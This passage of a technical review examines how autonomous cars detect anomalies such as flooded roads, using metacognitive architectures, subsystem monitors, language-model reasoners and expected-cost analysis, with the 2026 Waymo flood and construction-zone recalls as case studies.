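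$$\begin{aligned} i &: \; P,\ \neg P \\ i+1 &: \; \mathrm{Contra}(i, P, \neg P) \end{aligned}$$

The new belief records that $P$ and not-$P$ were both present at step $i$. Beliefs carry over from step to step by default, but $P$ and not-$P$ do not, so the program stops relying on either of them while it investigates. In *A Broad Vision for Intelligent Behavior* (Perlis, Cox and colleagues, 2013), each belief also has an identifier, which the program can use to distrust the belief, remove it, or change its priority. The program can also look up whether it has accepted or rejected the same belief before.

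If the car only suspends "passable" and "not passable", under these rules alone it would draw both conclusions again at the next step, because it still believes the map and still believes that the other cars have stopped. It has to distrust one of these premises, so it must again decide which is less entrenched. Active logic does let the car postpone that choice safely and check in the meantime whether it still has time to carry out a plan.

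It also doesn't search for contradictions that nobody has derived yet. Anderson and colleagues defend this by arguing that no program can check consistency in every case once its language is expressive enough, and that a hidden contradiction which matters will sooner or later produce a direct one. At 60 km/h, the direct contradiction may appear too late, particularly if it takes a long chain of inferences to get from a patch of smooth grey pixels to "impassable".

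### Note, assess, guide

Active logic is part of a more general design that Anderson, Perlis and colleagues call the Metacognitive Loop. A program running the loop monitors the world and its own performance. It notes when something violates its expectations, assesses what kind of problem this is, guides a response into place, and checks whether the response works. Their standard example of a machine without such a loop is an entrant in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles. It ran into a fence it could not detect and kept trying to drive forward until someone shut it down. A simple expectation such as "when I drive, I move" would have been enough to reveal the problem.

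The version that Perlis and colleagues describe has three linked networks, one for each stage. The first holds indications, which are types of anomaly, the second holds failures that could explain them, and the third holds responses. The host system supplies concrete expectations at the outer edge of the first network. For the car, one might be that traffic on an open road keeps moving. If the cars ahead stop, the violated expectation activates more general indications, which activate possible failures such as outdated information or a faulty sensor. These failures then activate general responses such as gathering more evidence or asking for help. The network moves from these general responses to specific corrections and sends the host the one with the highest utility.

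This partly gets around the problem of the missing cause. The car needs no entry for floods if it has one for "my information about this place is out of date", but its response is then as general as that entry. And because each network is Bayesian, it requires the probabilities that a purely logical approach avoids, in this case for rather abstract events.

Perlis and colleagues illustrate the loop with an imaginary robot that is looking for room 128 and finds a door marked 123. It checks the doors on either side, sees 127 and 129, and concludes that the 8 has worn to look like a 3. Like the stopped cars in the flood, the neighbouring doors are independent evidence that one reading is wrong. Unlike a moving car, the robot has no time limit for resolving the contradiction.

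Anderson and colleagues write that a system would already be a significant improvement if it recognised a problem it couldn't solve, moved itself to a safe state and called for help, even without finding the cause. Raja and colleagues recommend something similar for the flood, except that Anderson and colleagues put the safe state before the call.

There is little evidence that the loop works better than the alternatives. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, reviewed 36 architectures of this general kind and found no shared standards or benchmarks for comparing them. Many were based directly on human psychology and did not build on earlier systems.

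### When to adjust a policy and when to discard it

Anderson and colleagues did run one controlled experiment, in 2006, on a question that matters for the car: how bad must the mismatch be before an agent abandons a policy it has learned? Their agent lived on a grid of 8 by 8 squares with a reward in each of two opposite corners. It learned by Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in square $s$, and corrects it after every move:

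$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the square the agent has reached, $\alpha$ the learning rate (0.5) and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards (0.9). The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate, but 5% of the time it moved at random to explore.

The rewards changed without warning after 10,000 moves. Some changes were trivial, such as rewards of 19 and 21 swapping places. In the worst, a reward of 10 became a penalty of 10 and the penalty in the opposite corner became the reward. Each of the 22 changes was tested in 20 runs. The score was the reward per move as a share of the best achievable. Ordinary Q-learning eventually recovers because it keeps learning, but its score tended to be lower when the change was larger (a correlation of −0.85).

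The simplest loop discarded its whole policy after three unexpected rewards and relearned from scratch. This did much better than ordinary learning after large changes and slightly worse after small ones, where the old policy was still nearly right. A more sensitive version also flagged an anomaly when a reward took three times as long as expected to reach or average reward fell to 85% of the expected level. It reacted faster to large changes but overreacted to small fluctuations, and in some runs it went through three or four policies.

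The most elaborate version scored each anomaly before acting. A long delay or a drop in performance scored 2. An unexpected reward scored from 1 to 4, with 4 for cases such as a valuable reward turning into a penalty. After three anomalies, the agent added up their scores. If the total was above 7, it discarded the policy. Otherwise it kept the policy and explored more, raising the share of random moves by 10 percentage points for each point in the total and letting it fall back over 2,000 moves. For example, three delays total 6, so the agent would keep its policy and increase random moves by 60 percentage points. Two delays and a valuable reward that became a penalty total 8, so it would discard the policy.

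| Response after three anomalies | Score over all moves after the change | Score over the last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Q-learning) | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Discard the policy | 0.545 | – |
| Discard the policy, sensitive detection | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Keep it, 80% random moves for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Keep it, 80% random moves, declining | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Choose by severity | 0.567 | – |

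Choosing the response by severity worked best overall, but it beat ordinary learning by only about 7%, in a toy world. After some of the largest changes, it did worse than the version that always discarded its old policy, because it underestimated how much had changed. Its old policy steered it away from the corner that used to hold a penalty, so it rarely detected that the penalty had become a reward.

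A car cannot copy either response, because it can't relearn to drive from scratch over thousands of moves and must not steer at random near floodwater. Anderson and colleagues themselves warn that exploratory actions can be disastrous in some environments. The car can still use the graded threshold. If the mismatch is small, it can keep its policy and adjust it, for example by driving more slowly. If the mismatch is large, it should switch to a prepared fallback.

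They also give a condition for when such a loop is worth having, leaving aside its computing cost. With $D$ correct detections worth $V$ each and $F$ false ones costing $I$ each, it improves performance if

$$D \times V > F \times I$$

The camera monitor SelfOracle, at its looser threshold, gave about 2.5 false alarms for every correct one. Acting on all of them would be worthwhile if the benefit of a correct intervention were more than about 2.5 times the harm of a false one. This condition is easy to meet when the car responds by easing off the accelerator, but much less clearly met when it makes an emergency stop on a motorway.

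### Cross-checking the car's subsystems

In a real car, contradictory beliefs usually come from different subsystems. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, designed an architecture for this case and tested it on a simulation of a fatal accident in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her about six seconds before impact, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. At 1.3 seconds before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control, and the system had no way to alert the driver.

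Gilpin's architecture puts a monitor around each subsystem. The monitor translates the subsystem's output into simple symbolic statements, checks them against commonsense rules, and produces a verdict with reasons. In the simulated accident, the vision monitor classified its subsystem as unreasonable, because one thing cannot be a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at the same time. The monitor for the lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detected a large moving object and classified that as reasonable. The steering and braking monitor detected that the car was moving fast and straight, and recommended continuing.

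A component called the synthesizer then resolves the contradiction. It ranks four priorities: the passengers' safety, their sense of safety, their comfort, and the efficiency of the route. For each priority, it builds a tree of the conditions that must hold and searches the monitors' reasons for any that satisfy or violate them. Anyone can later trace a decision back through this argument tree, or ask what would have happened without one of the reasons. In the accident, the lidar detected a large moving object, which violated the condition "no threatening objects". The synthesizer therefore relied on the lidar, discounted the vision system's labels, and recommended slowing down and veering. It still gave vision some weight, because the labels, though unstable, all indicated that something was there.

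Gilpin also uses an entrenchment ranking, but ranks the goals at stake, so a report of danger can prevail even if it comes from the less reliable sensor. This seems the better approach for the flood, since wrongly trusting the map would do far more harm than wrongly trusting the stopped cars.

The accident test was a demonstration on a recorded log. The simulator could not show a pedestrian with a bicycle, so Gilpin edited the lidar data and added the changing labels by hand. The quantitative test used 18,538 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. Gilpin gave about half of the objects in each frame a wrong label or a slightly wrong size, and averaged ten runs. Reporting everything a monitor flagged was correct 85.6% of the time. Always preferring one subsystem raised this to 88.9%, and the safety priority raised it to 93.5%, with missed errors falling from 7.3%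 to 1.7%. The test provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary driving, where errors are far rarer.

The rules are the more serious problem. Gilpin defines a threat as an object that is large, nearby and moving, and counts passengers as safe if the car keeps its speed and direction and there is no threat. Standing water and the cars stopped in front of it are not moving, so a car that drove steadily into the flood would count as keeping its passengers safe. The architecture allows a better rule, but someone would have to think of it in advance.

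### Rules about other drivers, and rules from a language model

*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for the kind of evidence that the stopped cars provide. The program looks for groups of at least two nearby vehicles that did the same thing within a 20-second window. If several cars change lane in the same place and no junction explains it, the program infers an obstacle that the camera has missed. If a car ahead has stopped at a junction, it infers a red light. When the rules disagree with the vision network, the program follows the rules.

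In recordings from the CARLA simulator, some in bad weather, the vision network alone judged traffic lights correctly in 24% to 76% of frames. Adding the rules raised the range to 41% to 85%. For stopped vehicles blocking the road, the network alone was correct in 23% to 93% of frames, and adding the rules raised this to 100%. However, every frame in that test contained an obstruction and a group of cars avoiding it, so a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%.

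In a harder test, the one closest to the flood, the obstacles on the road were animals, which the network had never seen in training. Here the program consulted the rules only when the network's uncertainty was high. The network alone found none of the animals. With the rules, the program found 29% in one simulated town and 33% in the other, without false alarms. It missed the rest mainly because the network's uncertainty was often too low to trigger the rules.

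The rules would also lead the car to misread some floods. At a flooded junction, it would conclude that the stopped car in front was waiting at a red light. It would correctly stop, but would then wait for a green light instead of looking for another route. On an empty road at night, the car would have no other drivers to learn from.

Writing driving rules by hand is slow, so in *Multi-Agent Orchestration with the Common-Sense Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Azarafza, Ehteshami Bejnordi and colleagues (2026) had the language model Claude write them. Claude produced over a thousand rules, and the team kept about 100 that the simulator could support. One calls for slowing down a lot in heavy rain, and another for slowing down when the car can't see cross traffic. Claude writes the rules before the drive, so it causes no delay on the road, and people can inspect the rules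 before a car uses them.

Whether the rules are any good remains open, because the published results measure how well different steering controllers follow curves and give no separate accuracy for the rules. The surrounding system also shows how much still depends on numbers that people choose. It calculates an overall risk as

$$R = \min(0.5\,R_{\text{collision}} + 0.1\,N_{\text{faults}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{perception}} + R_{\text{traffic}} + R_{\text{intersection}},\ 1)$$

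where $N_{\text{faults}}$ counts faulty sensors, $L_{\text{perception}}$ scores poor visibility, and the last two terms add 0.15 at a red light and 0.1 at a junction. Up to 0.4 the car operates normally. Now take a flooded road with no vehicle in front, so that the collision term is close to zero. If the visibility score runs from 0 to 1, the worst visibility adds 0.2 and a lidar fault another 0.1, for a total of 0.3. The rain rule might slow the car, but the risk score would let it carry on. Azarafza and colleagues describe their weights as assumptions for city driving that motorways may require them to change.

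### A slow reasoner behind a fast detector

A language model can also reason about the scene in front of the car during the drive. It doesn't need a rule for floods, because its training text describes them, but it takes time to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) splits the job into two parts.

The fast part turns a description of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together. It compares this embedding with stored ones from past trips that went well, and raises an alarm if even the nearest is too far away. It ran 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, 357 times as fast as querying GPT-4 over the internet, and detected anomalies more accurately than GPT-4 reasoning step by step. The slow part is a large language model that starts only after an alarm.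 It decides whether the anomaly is harmless and, if not, which of several prepared fallbacks the vehicle should use.

By those figures, GPT-4 takes about 18 seconds to answer, and a car at 60 km/h covers 300 metres in that time. The planner therefore assumes a maximum waiting time and, after the alarm, allows only movements that keep every fallback reachable until the answer comes. Suppose the water is 100 metres away and the car can brake at 5 m/s². To stop in time, the car needs the answer within about 4 seconds if it stays at 60 km/h, or about 15 seconds if it slows to 20 km/h at the alarm. On their project page, Sinha and colleagues compare this planner with one that looks for a fallback only after the model has answered and another that prepares fallbacks but ignores the delay. They conclude that planning for the delay is essential. The maximum waiting time must also hold when the connection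 is bad, as it may well be in a thunderstorm.

A successor, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), moves the slow reasoning ahead of any alarm. Large models list the dangers that might arise in the area and find places where the vehicle could safely stop. After an alarm, a quick comparison of embeddings checks whether a place resembles a listed danger, and an ordinary planner finds a route that avoids such places. The team measured the times on a drone, and the last column converts them into the distance a car would travel.

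| Task | When it runs | Time | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find possible stopping places | In advance | 5.8 s | 97 m |
| List possible dangers | In advance | 3.7–15.7 s | 61–261 m |
| Set the thresholds | In advance | 3.9–5.4 s | 65–91 m |
| Check a place for danger | After the alarm | 0.011 s | 0.2 m |
| Plan a route to safety | After the alarm | 1.3 s | 21 m |

The quick check was also fairly accurate. On invented descriptions of driving scenes, its best version scored 90% (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe scenes), against 61% for GPT-4o and 83% and 86% for two small reasoning models when asked on the spot. GPT-4o recognised every unsafe scene but also rejected 77% of the safe ones. But the 90% depends on the choice of embedding model. The one that did best on driving scenes scored only 66% on data from a walking robot. The check also relies on a detector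 to name nearby objects, so it will miss water that the detector does not recognise, even if "deep water" is on the list of dangers.

Others have tried to make the model faster. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a compressed vision-language model meant to run on board and output either "normal" or "anomaly" in less than a second. It can therefore raise a better-informed alarm, but it cannot yet diagnose the problem. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) reports a check every one to two seconds for a ship, including the call to a model in the cloud. In a small test with artificially edited images, the system caught every hazard, with about 4% false alarms. An alarm starts a holding manoeuvre that lasts until a person takes control, and a ship in open water usually has time for that.

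### When the reasoner is wrong

A car can partly make up for slow reasoning by reasoning in advance or by slowing down while it reasons. Wrong answers are harder to deal with. Kimbrell and colleagues report that their rules were right about 95% of the time at best and 70% at worst, yet they expect that adding the rules will always bring an improvement. That can't hold in general. Suppose the vision network answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time and the rules do so 80% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree in 23% of cases, and in those the network is right more than four times as often as the rules. If the car always sided with the rules, its accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%. The rules helped in the experiments because the network they corrected was so poor. Consulting the rules only when the network is unsure is a sensible solution, but it relies on the network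 being unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

A language model's answers can sound attentive even when they don't distinguish abnormal scenes from normal ones, which makes the failure easy to overlook. *SENSE-VAD* (2026) tested a driving model on scenes in which people were behaving abnormally towards one another. When asked what it saw, the model mentioned the relevant people in 79.5% of the abnormal frames and 81.2% of the normal ones. When asked what the car should do, it reported an anomaly in 63.6% of the abnormal frames and 81.2% of the normal ones, so its reports were, if anything, weak evidence that a scene was normal. When asked about safety, it always reported a problem. A flood is a more physical anomaly and may be easier to recognise, but the result shows why such a model needs to be tested on normal scenes too.

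The way a model is questioned seems to matter a good deal. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) shows a model video that stops before the outcome, asks what the car should do rather than whether the scene is strange, and compares the answer with what the car then did. On 235 computer-generated clips, this caught 77% of the inappropriate actions, compared with 54% when a model judged the video in a single stage, but false alarms rose from about 7% to 12%. In the flood case, the comparison makes the contradiction useful: the car should stop but is still driving. A monitor that misses almost a quarter of inappropriate actions can support the car's other safeguards but can't replace them.

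Even a reasoner that detects errors reliably may not improve the outcome. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the model that triggers a correction can itself be mistaken. They also cite theoretical work showing that accurately detecting wrong classifications can make overall performance worse if the system has nothing better to replace them with. The car at the dip may have this problem, since it can have good reason to reject "dry asphalt" and still be unable to tell deep water from a shallow puddle. It then needs an action that is acceptable in either case, and slowing down early is usually one.

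## Choosing between driving on, stopping and asking the driver

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed the car and drove it in. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. The software responded wrongly even though its belief about the hazard was roughly correct.

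Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles it owned that could drive without a person on board. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a defect that can make the car slow but not stop for a possibly impassable flooded lane on faster roads. On the day of the accident, Waymo had already used weather-based controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when those roads might flood. It also suspended its San Antonio service for weeks.

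These were interim measures. Waymo wrote that it was still developing a final remedy, and NHTSA, in its May 11 letter *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing that remedy. In November, Waymo was still dealing with floods by taking cars off the road. It suspended its Bay Area service during a storm on November 18, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports another pause from November 23, before the forecast storms arrived. Such measures make a car less likely to meet a flood, but they don't change how it responds to one.

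Another recall that year involved a similar fault. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. With the second fault, a car may recognise the cones and still drive between them.

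In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. Freeway trips resumed on June 25, but *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eleven more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways starting November 11, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere and issued a new recall, 26E086, for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. At the end of November, it had no final remedy for this recall either.

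### The expected cost of each response

In both cases, the software may have weighed one danger wrongly against another. A designer can make this weighing explicit by calculating the expected loss of each response, which is the sum of the loss from each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. Let $p$ be the car's calculated probability of deep water, given the alarm, the second look and any flood warning. The losses in this example are invented and have no particular unit.

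$$C_{\text{drive}} = 1000\,p \qquad C_{\text{stop}} = 30 \qquad C_{\text{ask}} = 10 + 1000\,f p$$

Driving on has a loss of 1,000 if the water is deep and zero if it isn't. Stopping in the lane has a loss of 30 either way, for the delay and the risk of being hit from behind. Asking has a loss of 10 for disturbing the driver, plus 1,000 if the water is deep and the driver fails to deal with it, which happens with probability $f$.

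If an attentive driver fails 5% of the time, the expected loss from asking is $10 + 50p$. This is the lowest of the three responses for $p$ between about 0.01 and 0.4. The car should drive on below that range and stop above it. If the driver is watching a film and fails half the time, the expected loss from asking is $10 + 500p$, and asking is the best response only for $p$ between 0.02 and 0.04. The table shows these losses, rounded, for the probabilities from the earlier flood example.

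| What the car knows | Probability of deep water | Drive on | Stop | Ask, driver fails 5% | Ask, driver fails 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, negative second look | 0.5% | 5 | 30 | 10 | 13 |
| Alarm only | 4.5% | 45 | 30 | 12 | 33 |
| Flood warning, alarm, negative second look | 10% | 100 | 30 | 15 | 60 |
| Alarm, positive second look | 30% | 300 | 30 | 25 | 160 |
| Flood warning and alarm | 49% | 490 | 30 | 35 | 255 |
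| Flood warning, alarm, positive second look | 90% | 900 | 30 | 55 | 460 |

At 10%, the car should ask the attentive driver but stop if the driver is watching a film, although its belief about the road is the same in both cases. The driver's readiness therefore belongs in the car's decision. Raja and colleagues' advice to communicate the anomaly to the driver doesn't take it into account. For any failure rate, asking is the cheapest response when

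$$\frac{0.01}{1-f} < p < \frac{0.02}{f}$$

The two limits meet at $f = 2/3$. If the driver fails more often than that, asking never has the lowest expected loss, however sure the car is about the water.

The same arithmetic helps explain what went wrong in San Antonio. A slow car floats away nearly as easily as a fast one, so suppose that driving in slowly costs 5 for the delay and reduces the cost of deep water only from 1,000 to 900, for a total of $5 + 900p$. This is lower than the cost of driving on at full speed only when $p$ is above 0.05, and stopping already costs less than either by then, so driving in slowly is never the best choice with these figures. Slowing down is useful if the car uses the extra time to find out more or to stop, which the San Antonio car did not do.

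Stopping also does more harm in some places than in others. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that during the San Francisco storm of November 18, a Waymo car stopped on Oak Street in front of water spouting from manhole covers. It blocked one of the few passable lanes and made the traffic jam worse. The woman who filmed it said that lane was the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger spent an hour and a half in a Waymo car that pulled over about ten times and could no longer reach the company's support staff. At a loss of 30 each, ten stops are as bad as a 30% chance of driving into deep water.

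If the penalty for stopping is only 10, as on an empty side street, the car has no reason to ask the driver. If it is 100, as in fast motorway traffic, asking an attentive driver carries a lower penalty than stopping, whatever the value of $p$. A single fixed rule such as "stop at water" will therefore be wrong on some roads.

The car can also combine asking and stopping. It can alert the driver early and brake by itself if the driver has done nothing by the last point at which it can still stop. If the driver doesn't respond, the car then stops instead of driving into the water, so the expected cost is $10 + 30f$ whatever the value of $p$. For the driver who fails half the time, that is 25, which is lower than the expected cost of stopping outright. The formula assumes that drivers fail by doing nothing. It does not cover a driver who takes over, misjudges the water and drives in, because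 taking over cancels the car's own braking.

### Planning the transfer of control

The car does not have to accept the driver's failure rate as it finds it. It can measure the rate, for instance with a camera that shows where the driver is looking, and it can lower the rate by alerting the driver earlier. Planned transfer of control treats the handoff as a series of decisions and not a single one. The car keeps a belief $b$ about the driver as well as the road, using the POMDP model described earlier. With $n$ steps left before it reaches the water, the lowest cost it can expect is

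$$V_n(b) = \min_a \Big[\, C(b,a) + \sum_{\omega} P(\omega \mid b,a)\, V_{n-1}(b_{a,\omega}) \Big]$$

Here $a$ is an action such as sounding a chime or braking, and $C(b,a)$ is its immediate expected cost. The observation $\omega$ might be that the driver looks up, and $b_{a,\omega}$ is the belief after that observation. The program works backwards from the moment the car reaches the water. It produces a branching plan, such as "sound the chime, then hand over if the driver looks up and brake if not".

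If the probability of deep water is 10% and the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, with the earlier failure rates of 5% and 50%, the average failure rate is 27.5%. Asking straight away then has an expected loss of 37.5, so stopping is better, with a loss of 30. But the car could first sound a quiet chime, then ask if the driver looks up, with an expected loss of 15, and otherwise stop, with a loss of 30. This averages 22.5, so the chime reduces the expected loss by up to 7.5, provided that the car can still stop afterwards. The calculation assumes that only attentive drivers look up, which is optimistic because a driver can look up without understanding what is wrong.

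The same planning can begin before the trip. A route planner can avoid roads that neither the car nor its driver is likely to handle, such as a low underpass during a flood warning on a night when the driver is tired. It can also plan to transfer control to the driver early, on an easy stretch of road where a slow response does no harm. Waymo's interim restrictions are a crude form of this route planning for cars without a driver. They work only where someone can predict the danger, and flash floods are hard to predict street by street.

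A competence-aware system learns its own limits from people's reactions. For each kind of situation, it records how often a person approved its intended action or overrode it. It acts alone in situations where the approval rate is high enough and asks in the others. Each answer may also make later requests unnecessary.

The car's estimate of its own competence can mislead it when it treats different situations as the same kind. A car that has crossed 200 wet stretches of road with its driver's approval would estimate its competence on wet roads at more than 99%. If it has no separate category for floods, it will apply that estimate to a road under half a metre of water. Its experience with puddles then makes it less likely to ask the driver about the flood, when it most needs to ask.

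### When to stop reasoning

Every second the car spends improving $p$ leaves one second less for the driver to respond and the brakes to work. In the example, $p$ is 4.5% after the alarm alone, and the loss from asking an attentive driver is about 12. To see when a second look is worth the time, suppose the car first takes one with the test used earlier (90% detection, 10% false alarms).

The look will be positive in about 14% of cases. The probability of deep water is then 30%, and the car asks the driver, with a loss of 25. In the other 86% it drives on, with an expected loss of about 5. The average loss is about 8, which is about 4 less than without the look, provided the look takes no time.

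If the look takes so long that the driver can no longer respond in time, the car has to stop by itself after a positive result, with a loss of 30. The expected loss rises only to about 9, so the look is still worth taking. But if the look takes the car past its last braking point, a positive result comes too late to act on, and the expected loss is 45, the same as if the car had never looked.

On a motorway where stopping carries a penalty of 100, however, looking first and using up the driver's time leads to an average penalty of about 18, compared with 12 for asking at once. So the order of steps that Raja and colleagues leave open depends on the road. The car can resolve its beliefs first where the penalty for stopping is low, but where stopping is dangerous, it should alert the driver first and keep reasoning while the driver looks up.

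Further reasoning has no value when no possible result would change the action. With a flood warning, an alarm and the driver who fails half the time, $p$ is 49%. Another look would raise $p$ to 90% if positive and lower it to 10% if negative, but stopping has the lowest expected loss in both cases, so the car should brake without looking again. Metalevel control can therefore apply a fairly simple test. It can list the possible results of the next computation and skip the computation if they all lead to the same response.

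The car can also slow down while it is estimating $p$. In the earlier example, slowing down gave a language model more time to answer, and it gives the driver the same extra seconds. The car should not brake so hard that drivers behind it have no time to react.

### Choosing a path when several networks disagree

The expected-cost example assumes that the car has a usable value for $p$. A learned driving policy doesn't produce one. Robust imitative planning avoids the need for it by building caution into the choice of path. It trains several networks on recordings of expert drivers. Given a scene $x$, network $k$ assigns each possible path $y$ a probability density $q_k(y \mid x)$, which is high if an expert would be likely to drive that way. In its most cautious version, the planner chooses

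$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; \min_k \; \log q_k(y \mid x)$$

The method gives each path the lowest score that any of the networks assigns it, then picks the path with the highest of these scores. A less cautious version uses the networks' average score instead.

Suppose three networks give "keep going" scores of −1, −1 and −9, and each gives "slow down" −4. (These scores are invented, and higher is better.) The average favours keeping going, at about −3.7 against −4. The cautious version compares the worst scores, −9 and −4, so it chooses slowing down even though two of the three networks score keeping going higher.

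The method beat the best earlier ones at predicting how people drove in the nuScenes recordings, and it recovered from some of the unfamiliar situations in a simulator. But if none of its networks was trained on floods, they may all score driving on above stopping, even where stopping is right, because the experts they imitate rarely stop in an open lane in ordinary traffic. The planner can't choose a good path that every network rates as unlikely.

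An adaptive version asks an expert driver for help when the networks disagree too much to suggest a safe path. It then adjusts its model to what the expert does, so that it needs to ask less often later. In the cost example, this expert would have a failure rate of zero, so asking would be the best response for every $p$ above 0.01. The experiments therefore test how well a car can learn from good answers, but not whether the person in the driver's seat can give one in the few seconds before the car reaches the water.

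Another option is to let the car learn how cautious to be. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, trained a simulated car by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The car, which could only accelerate or brake, had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two vehicles that braked occasionally. It earned more points the faster it drove and the sooner it did so, and lost points for a collision.

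They then deleted vehicles from the map the car received, sometimes including the one directly in front. A car that had no information about these gaps learned to drive defensively. A second car, which also received a code for the kind of gap, adapted to each situation and generally finished sooner while still taking account of the risk. This supports the idea behind $p$ that a car with information about when its perception is unreliable can be careful at those times and drive normally otherwise.

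The code was exact, though, so when it indicated that the nearest vehicle ahead was missing from the map, it in effect revealed that a vehicle was there. A real uncertainty estimate would indicate only that the image is hard to interpret, and it would sometimes be wrong. The car had also encountered every kind of gap many times in training, so the result provides little evidence of how a car would handle its first flood.

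### Switching to a program with written rules

A car can also use its learned policy for ordinary driving and switch to a different program in critical situations. *ML-MAS* (Al Shukairi and Cardoso, 2023) combines existing driving networks with a rule-based agent that stores beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a trigger and a set of conditions.

1. Twenty times per simulated second, the network receives the sensor data and proposes a steering, throttle and brake command.
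2. A filter reduces more than 50,000 lidar points to 12, the two nearest in each of six directions around the car. It adds the car's speed and the state of nearby traffic lights.
3. If these data trigger one of the agent's plans and the plan's conditions hold, the agent's command replaces the network's. Otherwise the network's command goes through.
4. A plan can repeat its command for a set number of frames. For example, a braking plan repeats longer at higher speed, so that the network can't release the brake before the car has stopped.

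Al Shukairi and Cardoso report that adding the agent improved the networks' driving scores in the CARLA simulator. Engineers can also add a plan for a newly discovered problem without retraining the network, which could disturb what it already does well. Svegliato and colleagues' exception handlers share this advantage, but Al Shukairi and Cardoso's agent selects a plan using a fixed trigger rather than a belief.

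The design would need several changes before it could deal with a flood. The filter keeps only lidar points up to 8 metres ahead. A car at 60 km/h covers that distance in half a second and needs about 28 metres to stop, even with firm braking. The simulator also gives the agent the state of the traffic lights directly, so the agent never misreads one.

The evaluation runs on simulated time and ignores how long the programs take to compute. The simulated traffic in effect waits while the agent reasons, so we can't tell from the scores whether a switch would come soon enough on a real road.

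Control returns to the network as soon as no plan applies, which can be too early. Suppose the agent brakes for a car standing at the edge of the water, and that car then turns round and leaves. No plan covers the water itself, so the fair-weather policy takes over again and may drive in, even though the conditions that make it unreliable are still there. A safer rule would return control to the learned policy only once the agent has positive evidence that it is back in familiar conditions.

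### Adapting the policy on the road

All these methods leave the learned policy mostly unchanged during a drive and determine when to overrule it. Online adaptation, the first of the two plans in Raja and colleagues' paper, changes the policy while the car is moving.

Take a policy that has learned to drive in sunshine and meets rain. A lookahead method gives the car a belief $b$ about the current weather $z$, and lets it make a small change $\Delta$ to the policy's parameters $\theta$ at each step. It chooses the change that it predicts will earn the most reward $r$ over the next $K$ steps:

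$$\Delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim b}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{K} r\big(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}\big)\right], \qquad a_{t+k} \sim \pi_{\theta+\Delta}$$

The limit $\delta$ keeps each change small, so that one bad prediction can't ruin the policy. As the rain gets heavier, $b$ shifts and the policy follows, perhaps by leaving a longer gap to the car in front. To make these predictions, the car needs experience or a model of driving in each kind of weather that $z$ can stand for. If its designers planned for rain but not for floods, the car can adapt when sun turns to rain but has nothing to base its predictions on in a flood.

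Valiente and Pilly (2024) argue in *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* that training an agent in advance for every possible change is impractical, so the agent has to estimate its own competence and try something else when it predicts failure. One version of their agent has a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. They added an output that estimates how likely the agent is to complete its task, and how soon, using five probabilities $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_5$, one for each fifth of the available time. Values all close to 1 mean the agent is likely to succeed early, and values all close to 0 mean it is likely to fail.

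The agent uses this estimate to change its behaviour without retraining the policy. It takes the internal description $s$ of its situation, from which the policy chooses actions, and moves it in the direction that raises the predicted chance of success:

$$s \leftarrow s + \beta\,\nabla_s \sum_{i=1}^{5} \psi_i(s)$$

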